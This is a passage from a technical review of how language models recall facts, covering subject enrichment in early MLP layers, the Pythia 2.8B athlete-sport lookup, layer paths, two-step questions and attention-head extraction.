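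The attribute that the prompt asks for is often not near the top either. Geva and colleagues examined cases where an attention update at the final position had the model's answer as its top token. In the subject vector that the heads read from, the answer's average rank was 999.5. That is still within about the top 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, and a few very poor ranks could have inflated the average. But the attributes rate uses only the top 50 tokens, so it gives little information about whether "Apple" in particular is available.

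Kukreja and colleagues ran a better test, measuring how much more each MLP update favours words associated with its own subject than words associated with a different subject. They left out the right answer and the subject's own tokens. The difference was positive in all five models. Its peak before the last layer ranged from 0.04 to 0.40 units of output score across the models and usually came late, as at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Subject-specific enrichment therefore seems real but small in any one layer, at least when viewed through the output matrix.

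Tests of one relation at a time more directly support the claim that the subject token holds many attributes. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which an approximately linear map recovers the attribute from the subject's last token for many relations. Such a map can find information in directions that the vocabulary projection misses, but this doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

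### Following the lookup in Pythia 2.8B

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to see how MLPs look up a fact, and it avoids the vocabulary projection. It studies how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model from EleutherAI, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers chose this task because the model usually needs the athlete's whole name. Many people share the name "Michael" or "Jordan", so the model can't simply store the sport with either token.

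The researchers selected 1,500 athletes from Wikidata who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about the athlete, ending just before the sport. The example improved the model's performance, and the researchers used golf so that it wouldn't favour any of the three answers.

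The Google DeepMind team first looked for the point where the sport becomes readable. In the second post, they found that attention head 20 in layer 16 plays a central part in carrying the sport from the end of the name to the answer. They multiplied the head's OV matrix by the output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear classifier, or probe, made of the model's own weights, which reads the subject vector much as the head does. When they used this probe in place of everything the model computes from layer 16 onward, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

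They then applied the probe to the vector at the last name token in earlier layers. It identified the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and improved little after layer 8. Layer 6 is less than a quarter of the way through the network, much earlier than hockey appears in the projections for Messier. The models differ, and choosing among three sports is far easier than ranking 50,000 tokens, but the comparison suggests that attributes are present in the vector before the vocabulary projection shows them.

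The team also ran the model on the athlete's name alone, with no example or question, and the probe's accuracy dropped only slightly. As the enrichment account requires, the model therefore retrieves the sport when it processes the name, even without any indication that sport is relevant.

Replacing parts of the model with their average outputs let them split the early layers into stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier name tokens to the last one. Removing either layer's attention is catastrophic for recalling the sport.
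2. MLPs 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which the probe can read the sport. Attention from layer 2 onward contributes little.

The probe still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6 with later attention and the surrounding prompt removed, and 94% when more MLP layers were included. For athletes with two-token names, MLPs 2 to 6 still recovered the sport 86% of the time when the first stage was replaced by a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

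The result fits the sublayer knockouts, with one apparent conflict. Removing attention at the subject lowered GPT-2 XL's attributes rate much less than removing the MLPs did. The choice of subjects probably explains the difference. The last token of "Beats Music" is enough to suggest many related words, but "Jordan" is hard to link to a sport without "Michael".

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds a similar division of labour in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. In a causal tracing experiment, restoring layer-0 attention alone recovered 0.24 of the effect, restoring MLPs 1 to 8 alone recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94. No single MLP layer recovered more than about 0.03.

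Nanda and colleagues call the output of this process a multi-token embedding. An ordinary embedding table has one vector per token. The early layers in effect add a vector for the whole name "Michael Jordan", from which later components can read attributes such as his sport and team.

### Inside the five MLP layers

It remained to explain how about 50,000 neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 perform the lookup. (A neuron is what the table above calls a unit.) The computation can't be linear. Any linear function $f$ of the sum of two name vectors satisfies

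$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

so it can't give a high basketball score to the two real players without also giving one to at least one of the made-up names. The network needs something closer to a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" only when they occur together.

The simplest proposal is that a single neuron recognizes the subject and adds its attributes. If $p$ is 1 when the first name is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is defined the same way for the surname "Jordan", then a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, p + q - 1)$ is active only for Michael Jordan. It could then add all the model's stored facts about him in one step. Beckmann uses an idealized example like this to explain recall. In the version that Nanda and colleagues tested, each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates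 many neurons, so that the correct facts add up and the errors mostly cancel.

The third post from Google DeepMind reports several experiments that contradict this one-step account:

- If every neuron worked directly from the name tokens, the five layers could work in parallel. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers, performance fell significantly, especially for connections from layer 2.
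- If the same neurons wrote all facts about a person, damage to one neuron should affect those facts similarly. The team disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between two answers that are both years, his NBA draft year and an Olympics year.
- If the neurons that feed head 20 computed the AND themselves, their activation functions should account for most of the non-linear effect. The median share was about 23%, so much of the work had already happened in earlier neurons.

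The team also considered a two-stage account they call hash and lookup, in which the first MLPs scramble the sum of name vectors into a nearly unique code for each name, as a hash function does, and later MLPs map these codes to sports. In a pure version of this account, the scrambling layers would process known and unknown names the same way, and a probe on those layers would predict the sport no better than chance.

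The evidence only partly supports this. Probe accuracy improves fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, and known names produce larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1. However, the MLP outputs go 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the linear relation in the equation above, compared with 20% to 40% for MLPs with shuffled weights. Training therefore seems to have made these layers good at separating names that share a token, but they also start adding facts from the beginning.

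A few neurons had an interpretable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for baseball players, and replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect is to amplify a baseball signal that is already present. It also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

### Why a lookup may have no simpler explanation

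Nanda and colleagues stopped after six or seven person-months of work. They argue that memorization may be the obstacle. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so training has little shared structure to exploit, and the network may fit the facts in any way that works.

The fourth post from Google DeepMind argues more precisely that an interpretable algorithm normally computes meaningful intermediate results, as an image classifier might detect edges before shapes. In a pure memorization task, the only useful features are the identities of the individual examples and the answer itself. One can always describe a neuron as a weighted list of examples, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network as a sum of such lists, but this only restates the lookup table.

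An athlete's sport can sometimes be inferred from the name alone, because some names are distinctive or carry cultural clues. A probe on the summed name tokens, before any lookup, gets about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing at random among three sports. The argument applies to the part of the task that such clues don't cover, which is large for these athletes.

The failure also had less fundamental causes. The team had 1,500 facts to constrain 50,000 neurons, and they tested two specific hypotheses out of many. They also studied one relation with three possible answers in one model, and expected only simple recall about a named entity to work this way.

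More recent results on neurons in general are more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find interpretable features. A sparse description would make it easier to list the neurons a model uses to recall a given fact. But if the fourth post is right, such a list for Michael Jordan would reveal little about how the model recalls George Brett's sport.

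Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, and studying what those embeddings contain and how later layers use them. Nanda later called the project's results fairly negative, though he still counted its analysis of the overall recall circuit among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

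## Where enrichment happens in other models and in two-step questions

Most of the evidence for early MLPs comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B. Two later studies traced recall at the subject in newer open-weight models, mainly Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers it takes to recall a fact, and Choe and colleagues asked whether attention or the MLPs are responsible for the recall. Questions that require two facts in a row provide another test, because the second lookup can't start until the first has produced its result.

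### How many layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly with a one-token answer. One is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should give "German". Their method has two stages:

1. They find where the computation at the subject ends. They copy the subject's vectors from one layer into every later layer, so that the subject stops changing from that point on. The end point is the earliest layer where this freeze leaves the answer intact.
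2. They find which layers before the end point matter. They save the vectors from a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Starting from Merkel's embeddings, they jump as many layers ahead as they can while the answer stays "German". The skipped layers receive Gates's vectors, so they can pass on nothing about Merkel. The search then repeats from the layer where the jump landed.

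In the Merkel example, a jump from the embeddings to layer 4 still produces "German", but a jump to layer 5 produces "English". Adding a second jump from layer 4 to layer 8 also produces "German". The paper calls the remaining layers a minimal path.

The computation ended on average at layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though some facts needed layers up to 15 or even 20. The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. So the fact usually becomes available early, as the three-step account requires, but only after several layers have processed the subject.

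The paper's title also describes retrieval as non-contiguous, meaning that paths skip layers. This describes Qwen well, since 78.6% of its paths skip at least one layer. In Llama only 33.1% do, and the rest run through every layer up to the end point.

The redundancy result is stronger. When Hochman and colleagues let the search end at any layer, they found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup paths were longer, with about 9 steps in Llama and 10 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18, respectively. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the late part of the other. The search takes the largest available jump at each step and doesn't try every combination, so it probably missed some paths.

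The depth of the backup paths depends on the method. In a check where the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Merkel's own vector instead of Gates's, the main paths barely changed, but the backup paths ended three or four layers deeper.

### Whether the finished vector is enough

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vector at the end point is enough on its own to produce the answer. They used Gates's vectors in the earlier layers and Merkel's end-point vector in all later layers. Llama still answered correctly on 55.5% of prompts, and Qwen on 44%. When they instead let Merkel's vector form normally and then overwrote it with Gates's, the models failed to give the right answer more than 99% of the time.

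So the finished vector is necessary but often not sufficient. Some failures could come from Gates's vectors pushing the model towards "English", but the answer still failed for 37% of prompts in Llama and 63% in Qwen when the researchers put Merkel's finished vector into every layer, leaving no trace of Gates. That test is imperfect, because the first layers never normally receive a vector from layer 5 or 8.

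In a separate test, about half of the main paths in Llama, and 64% in Qwen, included at least one layer where later tokens must read the subject. Those tokens seem to take in information about Merkel before enrichment finishes, whereas in the three-step account the reading that matters comes after it.

These results are weaker evidence on whether the model loads many attributes at once. In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the subject, so the subject's vector can already depend on the relation. In the Merkel example, the model might be computing only her mother tongue. Prompts with the subject first showed no clear difference, but there were few of them.

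### Why edits might work in the wrong place

Hochman and colleagues also suggest why edits can work at layers other than those where tracing locates a fact, a mismatch that Hase and colleagues documented. If the subject's vector must go through several transformations before it yields the attribute, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact.

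This is plausible, but they didn't test it with edits. It also explains only part of the mismatch, because edits work at almost every layer, including ones that a minimal path may skip. Success at those layers needs another explanation, such as the overriding effect that Hase and colleagues propose.

### Early attention in Qwen models

The path search treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate attention from MLPs. Choe and colleagues separated them in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. For each test they used 100 facts that the model completes correctly.

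They first applied causal tracing to attention and MLP outputs at the last subject position. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar large effects from early MLPs. Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them also showed large effects from early attention, which were concentrated in a single early layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions. The paper concludes that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models.

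The paper's own severing results don't support that conclusion. For four models, Choe and colleagues found the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated, put the corrupted output back there, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Drop from severing attention | Drop from severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
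| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the MLPs did about ten times as much damage as severing attention, and in the DeepSeek model severing attention had no effect. Both gaps are larger than the one in GPT-2 XL, which the paper presents as the typical MLP-based model. The paper's appendix summarizes the results more mildly, saying that both attention and MLPs contribute in the Qwen family.

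Choe and colleagues put more trust in a third test, which knocks out sublayers and measures the attributes rate. In this test, removing early attention in Qwen substantially lowered that rate. They attribute the disagreement between tests to the fact that information can bypass one blocked attention layer by another route, but cannot bypass an MLP this way because an MLP works on a single position.

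That may be part of it, but the tests also differ in other ways. Severing measures the effect on the probability of the answer, and the knockout measures the effect on what the subject's vector projects to. Zeroing early attention also changes the input to every MLP above it. If attention prepares the vector that the MLPs use to look up facts, removing attention will ruin the lookup. Severing would then do little damage, because the restored vector may already contain what attention delivered. This explanation is an inference that no experiment on Qwen tests directly. It does match Pythia 2.8B, where the MLPs do the lookup but depend on early attention.

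### What early attention might be doing

Early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens in Pythia, but this can't fully explain the early attention effect in Qwen. Choe and colleagues tested this by building 100 prompts with one-token subjects, which leave nothing to assemble, and the effect remained.

When the subject is a single token, the noise changes nothing before it, so the attention output at the subject's position can differ between the clean and noisy runs only because of the subject's own vector. Given the architecture, the heads must either read and transform that vector, which would be a kind of lookup, or use it to decide which earlier words to read. The experiment can't tell which of the two happens.

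One-token subjects also produced a larger effect at the token just after the subject in all the models tested. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model continues its recall there when the subject has too few tokens.

The division between model families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large, and Llama-3.2-3B lost many attributes when the researchers removed early attention. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these predicted which pattern a model showed. The safest conclusion is that early MLPs matter in every family, and that early attention matters more in some models than in GPT-2 XL.

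### Two-step questions as a test of layer order

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of the country where Marie Curie was born is". It must identify the country as Poland and then look up Poland's capital. Poland isn't in the prompt, so there is no "Poland" token for the first MLPs to enrich. If the model identifies the country in layer 9, only the layers after 9 can look up its capital in the same pass. A model that stores facts about countries only in its early layers will fail, even if it can recall each fact separately.

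For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 32 to 80 layers. To remove shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model still answered correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite recalling each fact separately.

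To see when Lennon appears, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt designed to make the model describe that vector. Patchscopes can find an entity in early layers where the vocabulary projection doesn't rank the entity near the top. Across models, the intermediate entity was readable at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases.

For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first became readable there at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer first became readable at the final position at layer 13.5. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the figures were 27.1 and 30.7. Attention knockout and other tests showed important information moving from the earlier position to the final one, mostly in the middle layers. This order is expected if the model performs the steps one after the other.

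Biran and colleagues suggest that failures happen when the model finds the intermediate entity so late that the remaining layers don't hold the second fact. The timing data only partly support this. The entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, with the largest difference in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 for failed questions and 8.9 for successful ones). In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

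If the backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found let the middle layers compute most facts too, a late second lookup should often succeed. But those paths start from the embedding of a subject in the prompt, and neither study tests whether two-step failures occur mainly with facts that lack a backup path.

### Copying a late vector back into early layers

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with an intervention they call back-patching. They rerun a failed question and copy the vector at one position in a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer. A vector that already represents Lennon then passes again through the early layers, where facts about Lennon may be stored.

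Back-patching at the end of the first step corrected the model's answers to 32% to 66% of failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at the final position corrected 36% to 62%. The successful patches at the final position mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, which fits the idea that the early layers hold facts the later ones lack.

However, a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some repairs could happen by chance, especially where the right answer was already a close second. The figures are best read as an upper limit on what choosing the right layers could achieve. The patch also gives the network extra layers as well as access to the early ones, so the figures don't distinguish between later layers that lack the knowledge and a model that has too few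 layers left to finish the computation. Biran and colleagues don't present the method as a practical fix, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate step

A strict order of steps doesn't hold for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. Two-step questions followed the usual order. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was first readable at the final position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject (layer 5.6).

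A model can't have worked through four facts in order by layer 4. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers at the final position make a rough guess from the words of the question, and that later attention layers combine this guess with what the model has recalled. They tested whether the guess matters by adding noise. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens of the question hurt the answer more than disrupting the subject. In Llama 3 8B it hurt much less. The guess therefore seems to influence GPT-J, the weaker model, more.

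Liu and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions generated from early layers can be unreliable, but the inversion in Llama 3 8B remained after their filtering. Even in two-step questions, the answer can appear at the final position before the intermediate entity. It did so in three of the six models, in the averages that Biran and colleagues report for correct answers.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more orderly sequence in one trained model. The intermediate entity was clearly visible in the vocabulary projection by layer 5, and the final answer became more prominent only after that.

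Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that Llama 3 3B sometimes completes a two-step task with no sign of the intermediate answer. They gave the model ten worked examples of a task and then a new input, without naming the relations. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the year was correct. In most individual examples, the intermediate answer either clearly appeared or clearly did not.

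The strength of the trace left by the intermediate step depended on how the model represents the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well a single fixed shift turns the input's embedding into the output vector of the answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace ($r^2 = 0.65$). The correlation covers only 12 tasks, and $r^2$ fell to 0.30 when they replaced the vocabulary projection with a form of Patchscopes. The intermediate entity might also be present in a form that neither method can read. Still, for some questions that look like two steps, the model may have learned the combined relation as one. Those questions can't be used to study the order in which layers perform two lookups.

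### How written reasoning helps recall

Larger models combine facts better but still often fail. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model fails a two-step question when it can answer each step separately. Across four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, with no gain between 70 and 405 billion. Models that reason in writing did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of the time, against 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and o4-mini may have had other advantages, such as tools.

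Writing "Poland" helps, probably because the word becomes a token with its own embedding and passes through every layer from the first. The early MLPs can then enrich it like any subject in a prompt. Back-patching gives a late vector a similar second pass without the model writing anything.

Reasoning also helps with one-step facts, so that can't be its only benefit. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the preceding passage, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts. The test is strict, since one wrong answer in four can count as a failure.

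In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps the model recall facts it already has. The gains were larger for rare facts and for reversed questions, such as asking which band first played at a given club when the source text mentions the band before the club.

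Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler templated questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra tokens themselves seem to be useful. Very long filler stopped helping and then made the results worse.

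The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. Accuracy rose well above that of a control given meaningless text of similar length. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after seeing a list of the first nine.

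Neither study examined the models' internals, so any link to enrichment is an inference. Filler tokens could give the network more positions where it can repeat a lookup, and related names could add vectors already enriched with the right associations.

The same process can also mislead the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the hard questions correctly when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. But when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, reasoning with a false fact still led to fewer correct answers.

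## How attention heads extract the attribute

Even if the vector at "Music" holds many facts about Beats Music, the model has to get "Apple" to the final position and rank it first. Geva and colleagues argue that attention heads in the upper layers usually do this. Their evidence comes from what each layer writes at the final position and from the heads' parameters.

### Extraction events

Geva and colleagues applied the vocabulary projection to each layer's attention update at the final position. They counted an extraction event whenever the update's top token was the model's final answer. In symbols, an event occurs at layer $\ell$ when

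$$\arg\max\big(E\,a_N^{\ell}\big) = \arg\max\big(p_N^{L}\big)$$

where $a_N^{\ell}$ is the attention update at the final position $N$, $E$ is the output matrix and $p_N^{L}$ is the model's predicted distribution. If the attention update at "by" in layer 33 has "Apple" as its top token, attention has extracted the attribute there.

The same check works for MLP updates. The researchers also repeated the attention check while blocking the final position from reading certain tokens. The table gives the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer.

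| Updates at the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| MLPs | 31.3% | 41% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, everything except the subject blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, able to read only the last subject position and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention, able to read only the final position | 32.9% | 24.8% |

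Attention extracts the answer about twice as often as the MLPs do. It does so in about two layers per prompt, among the upper layers where blocking attention to the subject hurts the prediction most.

Blocking attention to the subject more than halves the rate of extraction events, but nearly 30% of prompts still show one. In some of these prompts, information about the subject probably leaks through unblocked layers. In others, the model may predict the attribute while relying little on the subject, since a prompt ending in "plays the sport of" has few likely answers.

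The count also misses attention updates that help the right answer without ranking it first. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) gave GPT-2 small a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. Attention wrote most of the information about both answers to the final position. But the heads supported "Apple" mainly by lowering the score of "Google", which would not count as an extraction event.

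An extraction event describes what attention writes, but the model's answer might not depend on it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested this dependence in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their prompts ask for facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the last subject token changed most when they swapped the relation. Then, on other facts, they removed only the information those heads carried from that token. The model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with matched contributions. So these newer models also depend on a minority of heads that read the last subject position.

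The heads' outputs also carry information about the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual heads just before the model produced the answer. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the probes picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only what each head had read from the last subject token, so most heads were not simply passing on subject information. Other analyses sort heads into subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads.

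### Feeding the heads an unfinished subject vector

If the heads depend on subject enrichment, they should be worse at extracting the attribute when they read the subject as it was before enrichment finished. Geva and colleagues tested this by taking the subject's vectors from an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20) and feeding them to the attention heads in all later layers. For example, a head in layer 33 would read "Music" as it was in layer 5.

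Giving the attention heads subject vectors from early layers lowered the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL by up to 50%. Early vectors at the other positions had a smaller effect, and one layer of processing was nearly enough for them. The extraction rate was 0.05 when the heads read the embeddings of the non-subject tokens and 0.59 when they read those tokens' vectors from layer 1.

This supports the order of steps in the three-step account, although some of the drop may occur because heads in upper layers never normally read vectors from layer 5. Much of the extraction still occurred, so either the early vectors already contain a good deal of information about the subject, or the heads can supply some of the missing association themselves.

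### Reading a head's parameters as a table

A head's OV matrix is the same for every prompt, so we can examine what it does without running the model. Suppose the head attends fully to a token $s$ whose vector is still its plain embedding $e_s$. The head then adds $e_s W_{OV}$ at the final position, and the score that this gives to token $t$ is

$$G_{st} = e_s\, W_{OV}\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ holds the output weights for $t$. Computing this for every pair gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The row for "iPod" ranks all tokens by how strongly the head promotes them when it reads "iPod".

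Geva and colleagues checked, for every extraction event, whether the answer was among the top ten entries in the row of any of the subject's tokens. At least one head passed this test in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Three examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Layer, head | Subject | Token read | Some top entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 13 | Barry Zito | ito | Baseball, MLB, pitching, pitcher |
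| 37, 3 | iPod Classic | iPod | Macintosh, MacBook, Philipp, Apple |
| 44, 16 | Philippus van Limborch | van | Dutch, Netherlands, Holland, Amsterdam |

The mappings came from about 150 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. Geva and colleagues call these heads "knowledge hubs" because their strongest entries cover hundreds of associations. Head 25 in layer 43 links Helsinki to Finnish, Blackhawks to Chicago and NSW to Sydney. Head 20 in layer 36 links Korean to Seoul and Norwegian to Oslo, but also Vietnamese to Thai.

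These entries are associations between words, and some are closer to stereotypes than facts. Head 9 in layer 31 maps "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, and "Hiro" to Japanese. In the table above, the head maps Philippus van Limborch to Amsterdam through the Dutch particle "van", which would also lead to Amsterdam for a Dutch person born elsewhere. The hubs may be one source of the name-based shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues identified in these prompts. The 30.2% figure therefore does not measure the share of facts that heads store.

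The table is also only an approximation, because a head in layer 37 reads a heavily processed vector rather than a plain embedding. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, measured how well such tables predict what heads do on real prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's table and its actual outputs was 0.85 for mapping countries to capitals, but only 0.46 for matching products and companies, a relation closer to "Beats Music is owned by".

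They then ranked the heads of Pythia 12B by their tables and removed the top ones for a given relation, up to 150 heads. Removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but barely changed accuracy on other relations (89% before and 90% after). Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models. These results are strong evidence that the tables identify the right heads. However, a head that maps the embedding of "France" to "Paris" may in practice act on a vector in which MLPs have already made Paris easy to find.

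### Copying or looking up

If attention heads "copy" the attribute from the subject to the final position, as is commonly said, they do so very selectively. The answer's average rank improves from 999.5 in the projected subject vector to 1 in the attention update.

The heads could cause the jump in rank without adding any knowledge. Each head reads only a small part of the residual stream, so it could move "Apple" to the top just by leaving out the information that competes with it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes an idealized network that works entirely this way. The subject's vector consists of separate blocks, each holding the attribute for one relation. Each relation has its own head, which reads one block and attends to the subject only when the prompt is about that relation. The heads store no facts, and the network needs no MLP to select the answer.

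At the other extreme, the vector might identify only the subject, and the head's matrix would turn "iPod" into "Apple". The OV tables suggest that heads can do this too. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart because an OV matrix is a linear map. If some direction in the vector for "iPod" leads the head to write "Apple", we could say either that the direction already represents Apple, or that it represents the iPod and the matrix maps iPod to Apple.

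How much of a fact is stored in the head's weights, rather than in the subject vector it reads, probably varies by relation. In Pythia 2.8B, the head that reads an athlete's sport needs only one direction for each of the three sports, so the knowledge about individual athletes must already be in the vector. A relation such as country to capital has a different answer for nearly every subject, so the vector may already contain a code for the city, or the head may hold an entry for each country. In GPT-2 small, some heads pass on only the subject's name, and an MLP at the final position does the lookup.

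The enriched vector can also partly determine which attribute is extracted. When Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another, the score for the first year's club rose and the score for the second year's club fell. Scores for clubs from other years changed little. The vector can depend on the year because the year comes before the name in their prompts.

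### Reading the attribute with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated the whole path from the subject vector to the answer as one function and asked whether a single linear map could replace it. Let $s$ be the vector at the last subject position in some middle layer, and $o$ the last-layer vector at the final position. For each relation, they looked for a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ such that

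$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To get $W$, they computed the model's Jacobian for eight example subjects and averaged the results. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. The vector $b$ is the average of $o - Ws$. The scale factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the averaged Jacobian underestimating the size of the change.

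The tests covered 47 relations, including facts, word relations and social stereotypes. For 48% of them, the map gave the same next token as the full model for a majority of subjects. The same method did poorly on the subject's raw embedding, so the map depends on what the early layers add. Adding a constant vector to $s$ without the matrix $W$ also did worse than the map.

The map also failed for some relations that the model recalls well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, such as "is owned by".

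To test whether the model uses these directions, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. They calculated how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the map would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then made that change inside the model. On the relations they examined in detail, such edits changed the model's answer about as reliably as replacing the whole vector with that of a subject that has the new attribute, such as a guitarist.

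They also found that the vector can still contain the attribute when the model does not use it. They misled GPT-J with prompts such as one stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top answer was right 2% of the time, but the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

The map works only over a range of layers. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked well on GPT-J's vectors from layer 7 to layer 17, and then its accuracy collapsed. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came right after the name. They suggest that the upper layers at the subject stop describing the subject and start predicting the next word. If so, some of the related words that the vocabulary projection finds in the top layers may be predictions of how the text continues.

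### Why heads are linear readers

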